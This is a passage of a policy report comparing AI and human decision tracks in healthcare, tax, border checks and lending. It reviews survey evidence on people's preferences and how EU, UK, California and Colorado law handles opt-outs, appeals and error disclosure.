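Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and also screen patients for suicide risk. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its AI may prescribe a drug the patient has not had before.

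Nolla's patients, who must be adults, photograph their faces, and the AI can prescribe certain creams and other external treatments for mild or moderate acne. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah office, defended the choice of acne as comparatively low-risk. Clinicians will check the AI's decisions first in all three pilots. The state has about 40 other proposals to evaluate. According to TechTarget, Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company may change a system significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Published error rates may then describe an earlier version of the system than the one a patient uses.

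### Tax returns and border checks

In Germany, automated assessment is the default for many tax returns. Since 2017 the Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. One such reason is an entry in a free-text field, which tax authorities must provide on returns that a computer could assess alone. Taxpayers can use the field for anything they think needs an official's attention, such as an unusual expense or a doubtful point of law. Officials also handle a random sample of returns and those that software flags as risky.

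The free-text field works as an opt-out, but only for taxpayers who understand what it does. It also matters when an employer or insurer reports a wrong figure. The law treats their data as the taxpayer's own statements unless the return contradicts them, so the error can go straight into the assessment. A taxpayer who spots the error later can object free of charge, normally within one month, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole case. It may raise the tax, but it must first warn the taxpayer, who can then withdraw the objection.

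Face matching at the US border is used for a much narrower decision, which is whether the traveller is the person in the passport. A camera takes a photo, and software compares it with passport and visa photos that the government already holds. US citizens can decline and have an officer check their passport by hand, but foreign travellers generally cannot. A rule in force since 26 December 2025 lets US Customs and Border Protection photograph all foreign travellers on arrival and departure, and it ended exemptions for children under 14, people over 79 and most Canadian visitors.

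A failed match is usually a minor problem for the traveller, because an officer then compares the face with the passport. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, publishes error rates for face-matching algorithms, and the best algorithms fail on well under 1% of good photos. The rate at a particular gate may be higher, since it also depends on the lighting and the age of the passport photo.

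### The four schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who chooses | Default | What the person saves | Published error rates | Way back to a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI arbitrator | Both parties, who must agree | Ordinary arbitration | 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time, by the association's own figures | None | A human arbitrator issues every award |
| Utah renewals | The patient | Renewal through a clinician | $35 compared with a Doctronic video visit, and possibly a long wait | Rates of agreement between the AI and doctors, from a small sample | Ask for a doctor at any point; in phase one a doctor approves every renewal |
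| German tax assessment | The taxpayer, through the free-text field | Machine, unless the return is selected for an official | No fee on either track; possibly a quicker assessment | None that would tell a taxpayer their own risk | Write in the free-text field beforehand, or object within a month |
| US border face matching | US citizens only | Machine | A little time; no fee on either track | Laboratory tests of algorithms, but not rates for each gate | Ask for a manual check; an officer also handles failed matches |

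German tax assessment is the only one of the four that regularly produces significant decisions no human has looked at, and taxpayers get no discount for accepting them. The two schemes that charge less for using AI still have a person approve each result. If Utah moves Doctronic to phase two, patients there will be able to save money by accepting a prescription renewal that no doctor has checked in advance.

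The defaults also differ, which affects how well people's choices show what they want. A Utah patient has to seek out the AI and click to accept it, so using it is some evidence that they want it. A German taxpayer who leaves the free-text field blank may be content with a machine, or may never have noticed the choice.

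## What people choose when the machine is cheaper, faster or less accurate

The schemes in use today reveal little about what people prefer, because each has one price and one default, and nobody can tell what its users would do if either changed. Bambauer and Risch varied both in an experiment that used the traffic ticket and three other hypothetical cases. They surveyed 3,971 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

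### The four cases

Each respondent read one case, about the ticket, the $20,000 car loan, the coffee shop's gift card or a place in a drug trial. In the drug trial case, the respondent has a rare, potentially life-threatening blood disorder. The standard drug helps only a little, but most patients who take the new one lose their symptoms. Either an employee of the drug company or a program decides who gets into the trial.

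The survey software randomly varied price, speed and past accuracy, as in the ticket case. A cheaper program meant, for example, 3% interest on the loan instead of 5%, or $100 for the trial drug instead of $200. Respondents also read whether the decision-maker would see only public information about them or private facts as well, such as whether they paid their bills on time. At the end, they could keep the decision-maker the software had assigned them or switch to the other.

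In the survey, the machine was never slower or more expensive than the human. Overall, 52% of respondents chose the machine, but that figure depends heavily on how often the survey gave the machine an advantage, so it is a poor measure of how many people like machine decisions.

### Price, speed and accuracy

When price and speed were equal and nobody knew how accurate either decision-maker was, 65% of respondents chose the human. Bambauer and Risch suggest people may have assumed the program would make more mistakes. But 60% still chose the human after reading that both were fairly accurate, and 64% did after reading that both were fairly inaccurate. Either most of this preference has another cause, or people didn't quite believe what they read about the program's accuracy.

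A practical advantage was enough to shift the majority from the human to the machine. The article reports that 65% chose the machine when its accuracy was unknown and it was either faster or cheaper, but that figure probably applies to a machine that was both. Across all levels of accuracy, 47% of respondents chose a machine that was only faster, 57% one that was only cheaper, and 66% one that was both.

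The table shows how the machine's share changed with each detail, averaged over all the others.

| Detail | Share choosing the machine | Share choosing the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 62% if the machine was cheaper | 43% if the price was the same |
| Speed | 57% if the machine was faster | 48% if the speed was the same |
| Machine's past accuracy | 66% if fairly accurate | 37% if fairly inaccurate |
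| Human's past accuracy | 67% if fairly inaccurate | 41% if fairly accurate |
| Default | 62% if the machine had the case | 42% if the human had the case |
| Information used | 53% if private and public | 51% if public only |

A better price affected people's choices about twice as much as a faster decision. Access to private information made no measurable difference, perhaps because opposite preferences cancelled out. One respondent said they picked the program because they didn't want a person to know their coffee-buying habits, while others may trust a person more with personal details.

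Bambauer and Risch's own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that people cared about price even more than accuracy. A lower price raised the share of respondents choosing the machine by 19 percentage points, but a change from fairly inaccurate to fairly accurate raised it by 29. When the choice was between an inaccurate machine and an accurate human, 17% chose the machine at equal prices and 34% chose it when it was cheaper. The lower price doubled the machine's share, but two-thirds still did not choose it. A bigger discount might have persuaded more of them, but the survey included only one discount in each case.

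Some of the 34% may have chosen well. A driver who loses pays $200 if the program decides and $300 if the judge does, so the program is cheaper on average unless it is more than one and a half times as likely as the judge to fine them. On the car loan, paying 3% instead of 5% would save about $1,080 in interest over five years, but the applicant has to weigh that against a greater chance of being wrongly refused. "Fairly inaccurate" is too vague for either calculation, so we can't tell from the survey how well people judged the risk.

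Bambauer and Risch also report that people leaned more towards the human as the stakes rose, but the pattern is weak. The share choosing the machine was 58% for the loan, 56% for the gift card, 50% for the drug trial and 44% for the ticket. The ticket had the lowest share, yet a $250 fine surely matters less than a $20,000 loan or treatment for a dangerous disease. The kind of judgement involved may explain the order better. Bambauer and Risch suggest that people saw the loan as a less subjective decision. The driver in the ticket case had rolled through the stop sign, and might hope that a judge would be more forgiving than a program.

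### What the default does

Respondents were randomly assigned the machine or the human as the default, so the default alone explains the gap between 62% and 42% in the table. In the article's statistical model, making the machine the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.77, a figure called the odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who choose the machine for every one who chooses the human. If an offer split people evenly when the human was the default, making the machine the default would lead 2.77 people to choose the machine for every one who chose the human, or about 73%. The average change in the survey was smaller because some versions of the offer favoured one side so strongly that few people were undecided.

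For whoever designs the offer, a default can do the work of a discount:

| Share choosing the machine | Human is the default | Machine is the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same price | 32% | 53% |
| Machine cheaper | 51% | 72% |

A provider could get about half of people to have a machine decide their cases by making that option cheaper, or achieve the same result at no cost by making it the default. People would face the same risk of error either way, but only the discount would compensate them for it.

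When the machine was fairly inaccurate and the human fairly accurate, making the machine the default also led about 18 in every 100 people to take the less accurate decision, roughly as many as the lower price did. Of those who started with the human, 17% switched to the machine, while 35% of those who started with the machine stayed with it. Clear information about accuracy worked against the default. When the human was inaccurate and the machine accurate, 72% of those who started with the human switched.

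Defaults probably have a stronger effect in real services than in the survey. Everyone in the survey had to answer "keep" or "switch", so nobody could overlook the choice, and switching took one click. German taxpayers, by contrast, can easily overlook the free-text field. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch suggest a forced choice, in which nobody has a track until they pick one. That would remove the effect of the default, but everyone would have to answer, including people who don't care. Bambauer and Risch also want lawmakers to give people's preferences more weight, but preferences that change this much with the default are hard to interpret.

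### How far to trust the survey

Survey participants had nothing to lose by their choice, since they earned 50 cents whichever track they picked. People may treat $100 off an imaginary fine quite differently from $100 of their own money. People who do paid tasks online may also be more comfortable with software than most. Even so, when the survey software rejected some participants for failing an attention check, and they lost their 50 cents, more than 20 asked the researchers to overrule it.

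The survey's most serious limitation for someone comparing two tracks is its vague wording on accuracy. "Fairly accurate" could mean that a program gets 80% of cases right or 99%. The survey therefore can't predict how many people would save $100 by accepting a 6% risk of wrongful refusal instead of a 4% risk.

The percentages for particular combinations of price, speed and accuracy are also estimates from a statistical model. As published, the model gives speed the same effect in all four cases, so it could easily hide differences in how much speed matters to, say, loan applicants who need a car now and drivers who don't mind paying a fine later.

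The main survey left out criminal cases, but a pilot included a criminal prosecution. People in the pilot showed no measurably stronger preference for a human decision in the prosecution than for the traffic ticket. This is another reason to doubt that stakes had a strong effect, although the pilot may have been too small to detect one.

Finally, Bambauer and Risch collected their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and asked about a specialised program that applies a set of built-in variables. Many more people have since used AI themselves, which will lead some to trust it more and others less, so it is hard to guess how the answers would differ today.

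### Why another survey found a preference for humans

A newer survey seems to contradict these results. In 2025 Bosri and colleagues asked 777 respondents how acceptable they found an assessment by an employee and one by an AI. Each person considered one of four cases. The table gives the share who called each assessment somewhat or completely acceptable.

| Case | Employee | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
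| Job application | 76% | 44% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 73% | 46% |
| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for the employee was statistically significant in every case except insurance.

Higher stakes don't explain the difference between the surveys well. The gap was widest for jobs and mortgages, and much smaller for prison sentences, where a person has the most to lose. Fewer than half of respondents found even an employee's assessment of a prisoner acceptable. The surveys also differed on loans. Most of Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose the machine for a car loan, while the newer survey found a clear preference for an employee on a mortgage. A mortgage is a bigger commitment, but probably not different enough in kind to reverse people's views.

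The question format explains more, because respondents rated the employee first and then the AI that would replace the employee, but never chose between them. Someone could find the employee more acceptable and still pick the AI to save $1,000, or find both acceptable and pick whichever is quicker.

The AI's odd history may also have put people off. In the mortgage case, an insurance company had built it from data on past applicants from minority groups. In the hiring case, a recruitment firm had built it from the résumés of applicants with criminal backgrounds. Bosri and colleagues used these details in later questions about privacy and bias. A respondent could reasonably object to this AI without objecting to machine decisions in general.

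Most importantly, the AI offered respondents no benefit, as they read nothing about its price, speed or error rate. The closest match in the older survey is the version with equal prices, equal speed and unknown accuracy, in which 65% chose the human. On that comparison, the two surveys largely agree that people lean towards a human when the machine has no known advantage. The surveys measured different things, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference between them contributed to the disagreement. The missing price and speed benefits probably explain most of it, the format and the unusual AI some of it, and the stakes little.

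In a 2026 experiment, job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring processes that differed in several features at once (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). They were 27 percentage points more likely to pick a process if a human made the final decision instead of the AI alone. A right to appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit also made a process more popular, but each had a smaller effect.

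In this experiment, the value job seekers put on protections such as a right to appeal hardly changed with the system's error rate. Any change was smaller than five percentage points, although the experiment couldn't establish this for human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with the expected-cost formula, which implies that a right to appeal should be worth more when a system errs more often, because there are more mistakes to correct. People may value these protections for reasons other than correcting errors, or they may not adjust for error rates as the formula assumes.

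### Whether a robot judge seems fair

People can accept a machine decision because it is cheap and still think it less fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) measured how fair such decisions seemed to 1,710 people, a sample that resembled the US population. Participants read about John Smith, who, depending on the version, fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had decided the case and others that an algorithm had. The text described both as highly competent.

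Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. When Chen and colleagues repeated the bail case with about 5,000 people, the gap was 0.58 points. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the stakes affect the gap, the effect is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

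Letting John speak at a hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did making the decision one that anyone could follow, with a flowchart showing how each factor counted. Both changes helped the algorithm about as much as the human, even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words. A human who offered both a hearing and a clear decision rated highest. An algorithm that offered both seemed no less fair than a human who offered neither, which is relevant to cheap, routine decisions, where human review may be only a quick look at the papers, as in the traffic court.

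Chen and colleagues also asked what participants believed about the decision-maker. The belief that algorithms are less accurate explained about 29% of the gap in the bail case, and the belief that they are less thorough explained another 27%. Doubts that the decision-maker had understood John explained 12%, and doubts that John had been able to voice his arguments explained only 2%. These percentages are rough because they depend on strong assumptions about cause and effect.

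If they are roughly right, good evidence of accuracy could close much of the gap. Describing a program as accurate may not be enough. Participants in the bail case had read that the algorithm could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", and many still expected it to make more mistakes than a judge. The same scepticism may explain why 60% of Bambauer and Risch's respondents preferred the human even when both were fairly accurate. A published error rate from an independent test might be more convincing, but neither study tried that.

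The fairness gap has persisted even though AI has become much better. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, and Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found it again for machines that decide alone, though it mostly disappeared when a human had the final say. But these studies measured ratings of fairness, and a person might well rate the judge as fairer and still take the $200 fine.

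### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists call avoiding a program even when it does better than a person *algorithm aversion*. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on how to reward participants in experiments on human and AI decisions, cites two of the best-known studies. One found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and the other that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

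Aversion in the strict sense means turning down the machine when it is the more accurate option, so a patient who avoids a program because it makes more mistakes than a doctor is being sensible rather than averse. Most people in Bambauer and Risch's survey did not show strict aversion. When the machine was fairly accurate and the human fairly inaccurate, 79% chose the machine. The 21% who chose the human are not clear evidence of aversion, because 26% made the opposite mistake and chose an inaccurate machine over an accurate human. Some people in both groups were probably sticking with the default or, in the second group, taking the lower price.

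The survey does show a milder preference for humans. When price, speed and accuracy were the same, between 60% and 65% chose the human. Many of them switched to the machine for a modest benefit, which suggests that their preference wasn't very strong. People also seem to trust algorithms more on some tasks than on others. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people trusted computers over human experts on tasks that seemed objective. People may see a loan decision as more objective than a ruling on a rolling stop.

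Seeing a machine get a case wrong put people off in the original research, but respondents in the survey only read a sentence about past accuracy. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a program might avoid it next time, even if its error rate were lower than the bank employee's.

Studies with real money are rarer. The most recent, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), recruited 600 people online, a quarter of them as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible lottery prize to donate, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decision if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with a human, knowing which they had, while the rest had no adviser. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they donated.

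That is good evidence against a general dislike of AI, and it involves a current model. But the participants kept control, because they could ignore anything the AI told them. A driver who chooses the program in traffic court gives up that control, and so may be warier of the program than of an AI adviser.

Real users give up more control, but their choices are harder to interpret. Doctronic's patients in Utah had actual prescriptions to renew, but nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from their requests without knowing how many others saw the offer and went to a doctor instead. Some patients may also have known that a doctor still checked every renewal, so even a high rate would not show how many would accept a decision by the machine alone.

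## Which laws let people opt in, opt out or appeal

In Bambauer and Risch's survey, people chose the machine more often when it was the default, and for many real decisions the law sets the default. EU law bars machines from making significant decisions alone unless an exception applies, and whether the person gets a choice depends on the exception. UK law now lets machines make most decisions, and people can appeal to a human afterwards. California will introduce an opt-out on 1 January 2027, but businesses can usually offer an appeal instead.

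### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Algolia's *Article 22. Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces in full, gives people the right in paragraph 1 not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that this paragraph is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The court rejected the view that it is an opt-out, which is how Huq read it and which might lead a company to conclude that it can automate these decisions until somebody objects.

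An organisation therefore needs one of the three exceptions in paragraph 2 before it lets a machine decide:

| Exception | Example | Choice before the decision | Way back to a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An online lender decides on a loan | None | Ask for a person to step in, and contest the decision |
| An EU or national law authorises it | German tax assessment | Whatever that law provides, such as the free-text field | Whatever that law provides, such as a free objection |
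| The person gives explicit consent | A program renews a prescription | Opt-in | Ask for a person to step in, and contest the decision |

In the contract exception, the contract is the loan or the job itself, not an agreement to let a machine decide. Someone who applies for a loan online may never have agreed to an automated decision, but the lender can still use one if it shows that this was necessary for the loan. The lender doesn't have to offer a human decision beforehand, so the applicant can only ask for one after an automated refusal.

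How much choice Europeans have therefore depends on what "necessary" means. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that automation isn't necessary if a company has another effective and less intrusive way to decide. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a program to sift them. But a lender whose staff could easily assess every application would struggle to use the exception. It would probably have to ask for explicit consent, which the applicant could refuse.

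Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. To let a machine decide on the basis of such data, an organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest; a contract is not enough. Doctronic would need that consent or such a law to offer fully automated renewals in the EU, because it could hardly renew a prescription without health data.

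Breaking these rules can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the SCHUFA case, the Court also had to decide which step in a loan refusal counted as the decision. A lender had turned someone down after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and asked it to delete entries they believed were wrong. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculates scores but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplies information and that the lender decides.

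If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, had supposedly decided nothing. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

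A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result of the score. But if the lender also weighs the applicant's income and savings, and often departs from the score, the score probably doesn't count as a decision. An applicant can't easily find out which a lender does, because the answer depends on how the lender treats other applicants.

The ruling also makes it less clear whom to ask for a human review. Staff at the credit agency can correct the data or the score, but only the lender can grant the loan, and its staff may not know why the score is low. An applicant with a wrong entry on file may therefore need a review from both.

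### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could use the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would also replace the person's right in paragraph 1 with a list of the cases in which a machine may decide alone.

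The new wording of paragraph 1 would probably change little, since a rule that allows something only in three cases still prohibits it in all others. The change to the contract exception matters more. A lender must decide whether to lend before it signs a loan contract, so the decision is always necessary in some sense. If it no longer matters whether a person could make that decision, nearly any lender could automate it, and few would have reason to ask for consent.

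National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, at first dropped the change. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its absence from the first compromise text. But a milder version came back in April. The second compromise, explained in the Council's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions, and moves the loosening to recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble. Under the recital, automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to make the decision.

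The Council of the EU's revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach. Under its recital, companies with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This covers only the choice between automated methods, so it doesn't help an applicant who wants a person to decide.

Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the articles. A court could still read "necessary" fairly strictly under the Council's version, but would find that much harder under the Commission's. Both versions would make it easier for a company to automate decisions without asking.

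The Council had planned to settle its position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from a Czech trade association, reports that governments led by Germany asked for more time. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) covers personal data, research, AI and cookies, but not automated decisions. The May draft is therefore the best available guide to the Council's position on Article 22, although the October wording may differ.

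The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June two of its committees published a joint draft that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That could still change, given the more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's data protection and online privacy rules that the privacy group noyb analyses in its *Ranking*. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the Council. The present Article 22 applies until that text becomes law.

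### The UK's appeal after the decision

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines the main terms, 22B sets the restrictions, 22C lists the safeguards and 22D lets ministers refine the definitions by regulation.

For most decisions, an organisation can let a machine decide alone if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its own legitimate interests. It no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person step in if they ask.

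British law also gives people a general right to object to the use of their personal data, which might serve as an opt-out. The right applies when an organisation justifies the use by its legitimate interests or a public task, but the organisation can refuse if it has compelling grounds. It doesn't apply when the justification is a contract, so many loan applicants couldn't use it.

According to the ICO, a machine may use sensitive data in a significant decision if the organisation bases the decision entirely on explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and in either case the organisation must also meet a "substantial public interest" condition.

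If a lender's program takes into account disability benefits or clinic payments in an applicant's bank transactions, the lender would probably need the applicant's explicit consent, which would give the applicant a real choice before the decision. If the program looked only at salary and rent, the applicant would have no such choice. Most lenders would presumably rather remove the health data than set up a process for staff to decide the applications of people who refuse.

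The law also bars organisations from relying on a "recognised legitimate interest" to make significant decisions that are solely automated. A recognised legitimate interest is a purpose that the law has approved in advance as being in the public interest. An organisation acting for such a purpose doesn't have to weigh the effect on the person.

These rules apply only if a machine has made the decision, and the ICO doesn't count a program that just applies a rule set by a person. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, a person made the decision. A lettings platform does make decisions about would-be tenants if it judges them from their rental history and payment behaviour. By the same reasoning, a lender that automatically rejects everyone under 18 is applying a human rule, but it would be letting a machine decide if it used a program to predict who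 will fail to repay. A person rejected under a fixed rule may therefore have no right to a human review, even if the program has their age wrong.

The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but the ICO's draft guidance defines a decision to include conclusions that may influence what somebody else does, which could well cover a credit score. The guidance was last updated on 31 March and was still a draft in June 2026, so its interpretation of the Articles may change, although the Articles are already in force.

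### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. They apply to for-profit businesses only if they have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians or households a year, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The rules would not cover the traffic court in the earlier example, because it is a public body.

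As in Europe, the rules don't apply if a person is properly involved in the decision. That person must understand the program's output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must give the consumer a notice that explains how to opt out before it uses the program.

Someone who opts out before the program starts processing their case can stop the business from using it on them. If they opt out later, the business has up to 15 business days to stop. Many programs finish in seconds, so a late opt-out will often come after the decision, which the rules don't require the business to undo.

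Section 7221(b) of the rules lets a business withhold the opt-out in three situations:

- **Human appeal.** The business lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who understands the program's output and can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider any information the person provides, and the business must make appealing easy.
- **Admission and hiring.** The business uses the program only to assess how well someone would do at work or on a course, in order to decide whether to admit or hire them. The program must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.
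- **Allocating work and setting pay.** The business uses the program only for these purposes, and the same two conditions apply.

The business decides whether to offer consumers an opt-out or an appeal. Many businesses will probably prefer an appeal, because it takes up human time only when somebody contests a result. An opt-out requires a separate process for everyone who refuses the machine, including people it would have approved.

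An appeal may suit a consumer who mainly wants a quick answer and a way to correct a wrongful refusal, but not one who objects to machine decisions altogether.

If an employer's hiring program meets the conditions for an exception, the employer doesn't have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal. The exceptions cover hiring, work allocation and pay, but not promotion or dismissal, so an employee whom a program selects for dismissal must either have had a chance to opt out or be able to appeal.

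### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in significant decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have let people appeal an unfavourable decision, with human review if technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law covers programs that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. People must be able to find out that an organisation is using such a program and, after an unfavourable result, get an explanation. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but the organisation has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The usefulness of this appeal will depend on how the state's attorney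 general, who enforces the law, interprets that limit.

The new law doesn't include an opt-out. Since July 2023, Colorado's separate privacy act has let people opt out of profiling used for significant decisions, but a business can refuse if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. The act also exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, so it is of little use to someone applying for a bank loan.

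### One loan application under each law

Suppose someone applies online for a car loan of about $20,000. They have always paid their debts on time, but their credit file wrongly shows a missed payment. The lender's program refuses the loan within a minute, and no person looks at the case. The table shows what the applicant can do under the rules that will apply from January 2027.

| Where the applicant lives | Before the decision | After the refusal |
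| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, if the lender relies on the contract exception | No choice | Ask for a human review |
| EU, if the lender relies on explicit consent | Accept or refuse the machine | Ask for a human review |
| UK | No choice, unless the program uses sensitive data and the lender relies on consent | Ask for a human review |
| California, for a car for personal use | No choice | Get the main reasons and dispute the credit file, but no right to a human review |
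| California, for a vehicle for the applicant's business | Opt out, unless the lender offers an appeal instead | Appeal to a human, if the lender chose that exception |
| Colorado | No right to refuse the machine | Correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as is commercially reasonable |

The Californian results differ because the state's privacy act exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That law covers loans for personal and household purposes, so most people who borrow for themselves probably won't get the new rights, even though lending is on California's list of significant decisions. A self-employed gardener who needs a van for work could get them if the lender is large enough for the rules to apply. Even then, another exemption covers much of the information in credit reports.

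The Californian who wants a car for personal use still has some help from federal law. The lender must give the main reasons for the refusal or explain how to ask for them. The applicant can then dispute the missed payment with the credit agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate. If the dispute succeeds, the agency corrects the file, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider the application, so the applicant may have to apply again.

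Borrowers in the EU also have a newer right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. Applicants can ask for a person to step in whenever the lender's assessment of their finances involved automated processing. They can get an explanation, give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 because it applies even if the program didn't decide alone, so applicants don't have to show how strongly the lender relied on a score. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. Like the contract exception, it doesn't let applicants refuse automated processing beforehand.

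For this applicant, an appeal may be more useful than an opt-out. Once they know the reason for the refusal, they can show the reviewer that they made the payment. If they had opted out, a loan officer might have read the same credit file and refused them for the same reason, several days later.

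## What people must be told about the risk of error

To choose sensibly between the tracks, the loan applicant needs to know how likely the program is to be wrong about their case. The GDPR, the UK's version of it and California's rules all make organisations explain how a program reaches its decisions, but none expressly requires them to disclose its error rate.

### What a person needs to know

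Six facts could affect the choice. The table shows them for the earlier worked example, in which the program wrongly refuses 6% of good applicants and the human wrongly refuses 4%.

| Fact | Why it could change the choice |
| --- | --- |
| Overall error rate | A program that gets 20% of cases wrong is a much worse offer than one that gets 6% wrong |
| Direction of the errors | If nearly all the errors are wrongful approvals, a good applicant has little to fear |
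| Error rate for people like them | An average of 6% can hide a rate of 12% for the applicant's group |
| Severity of a mistake | The machine is the better deal if a wrongful refusal costs $3,000, and the human is if it costs $10,000 |
| Human track's error rate | If loan officers wrongly refused 10%, the slower and more expensive track would also be the riskier one |
| Chance of correction | A wrongful refusal matters less if a free appeal usually reverses it |

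Providers are probably most likely to publish an overall error rate, but applicants have little use for it if they know the chance of a wrongful refusal for people like them.

The applicant already knows something about how serious an error would be, such as how badly they need the car. Only the lender can tell them whether a refusal will appear on their credit file or how soon they can apply again. Patients are at a greater disadvantage, because they may have no idea what harm a wrong renewal could do.

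A lender that has tested its program knows how often the program is wrong, and applicants have no way to find out. People do accept many risks without seeing any figures, including the risk of riding in a taxi. But taxi passengers know from long experience roughly how safe taxis are, and the driver doesn't know much more than they do.

### What the GDPR requires

An organisation that lets a machine make a significant decision about someone must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects their data, and again if they ask.

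The leading case on these words is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency sent her a score and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the judgment, that information suggested her credit standing was very good, even though the agency had in fact profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

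The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

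Such an explanation can help someone find a mistake in their own case, but the next customer can't learn from it how often the agency's scores are wrong. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose more, including a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's. Even that list would have shown only whether the agency applied its rule consistently, not how well the rule predicts who will pay.

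A Swedish decision has the same limit. The country's data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna in 2022 because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always lead to a refusal, as Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. Knowing those circumstances helps people who would fail under the rules, but not someone the program refuses by mistake.

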